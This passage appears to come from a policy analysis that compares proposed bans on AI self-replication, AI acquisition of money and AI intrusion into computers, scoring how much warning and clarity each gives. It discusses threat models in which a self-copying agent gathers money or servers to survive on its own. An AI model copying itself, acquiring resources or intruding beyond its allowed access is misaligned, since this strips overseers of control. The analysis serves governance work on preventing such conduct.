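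| Warning | Low. The first unauthorized copy may already be out of reach | Medium. The agent may need money before it can survive alone | Low. The violation is already an intrusion, though worse harm may follow |

The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because the importance of each criterion depends on the purpose. A government that wants warning might start with money, despite its low score for severity, and respond to a first violation by freezing the account and investigating the agent. If it wants a violation it can punish, intrusion would be the better choice, because the rule is clear and there is usually a victim.

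A ban on autonomous replication is clear only if it uses the narrow wording, which prohibits the act itself. That wording gives little warning because it applies only once a system has copied itself. The Beijing and Global Call versions apply earlier and would give more warning, but they would be less clear and would cover many harmless models.

Even if the bans on money and intrusion were perfectly enforced, someone could still deliberately give a self-copying system a server. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a machine able to run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour. The narrow ban on copying has the same gap if the person who releases the system is also its operator and approves every machine it reaches. Closing that gap would also require a use line that forbids people to release an AI system that spreads to computers whose owners haven't agreed.
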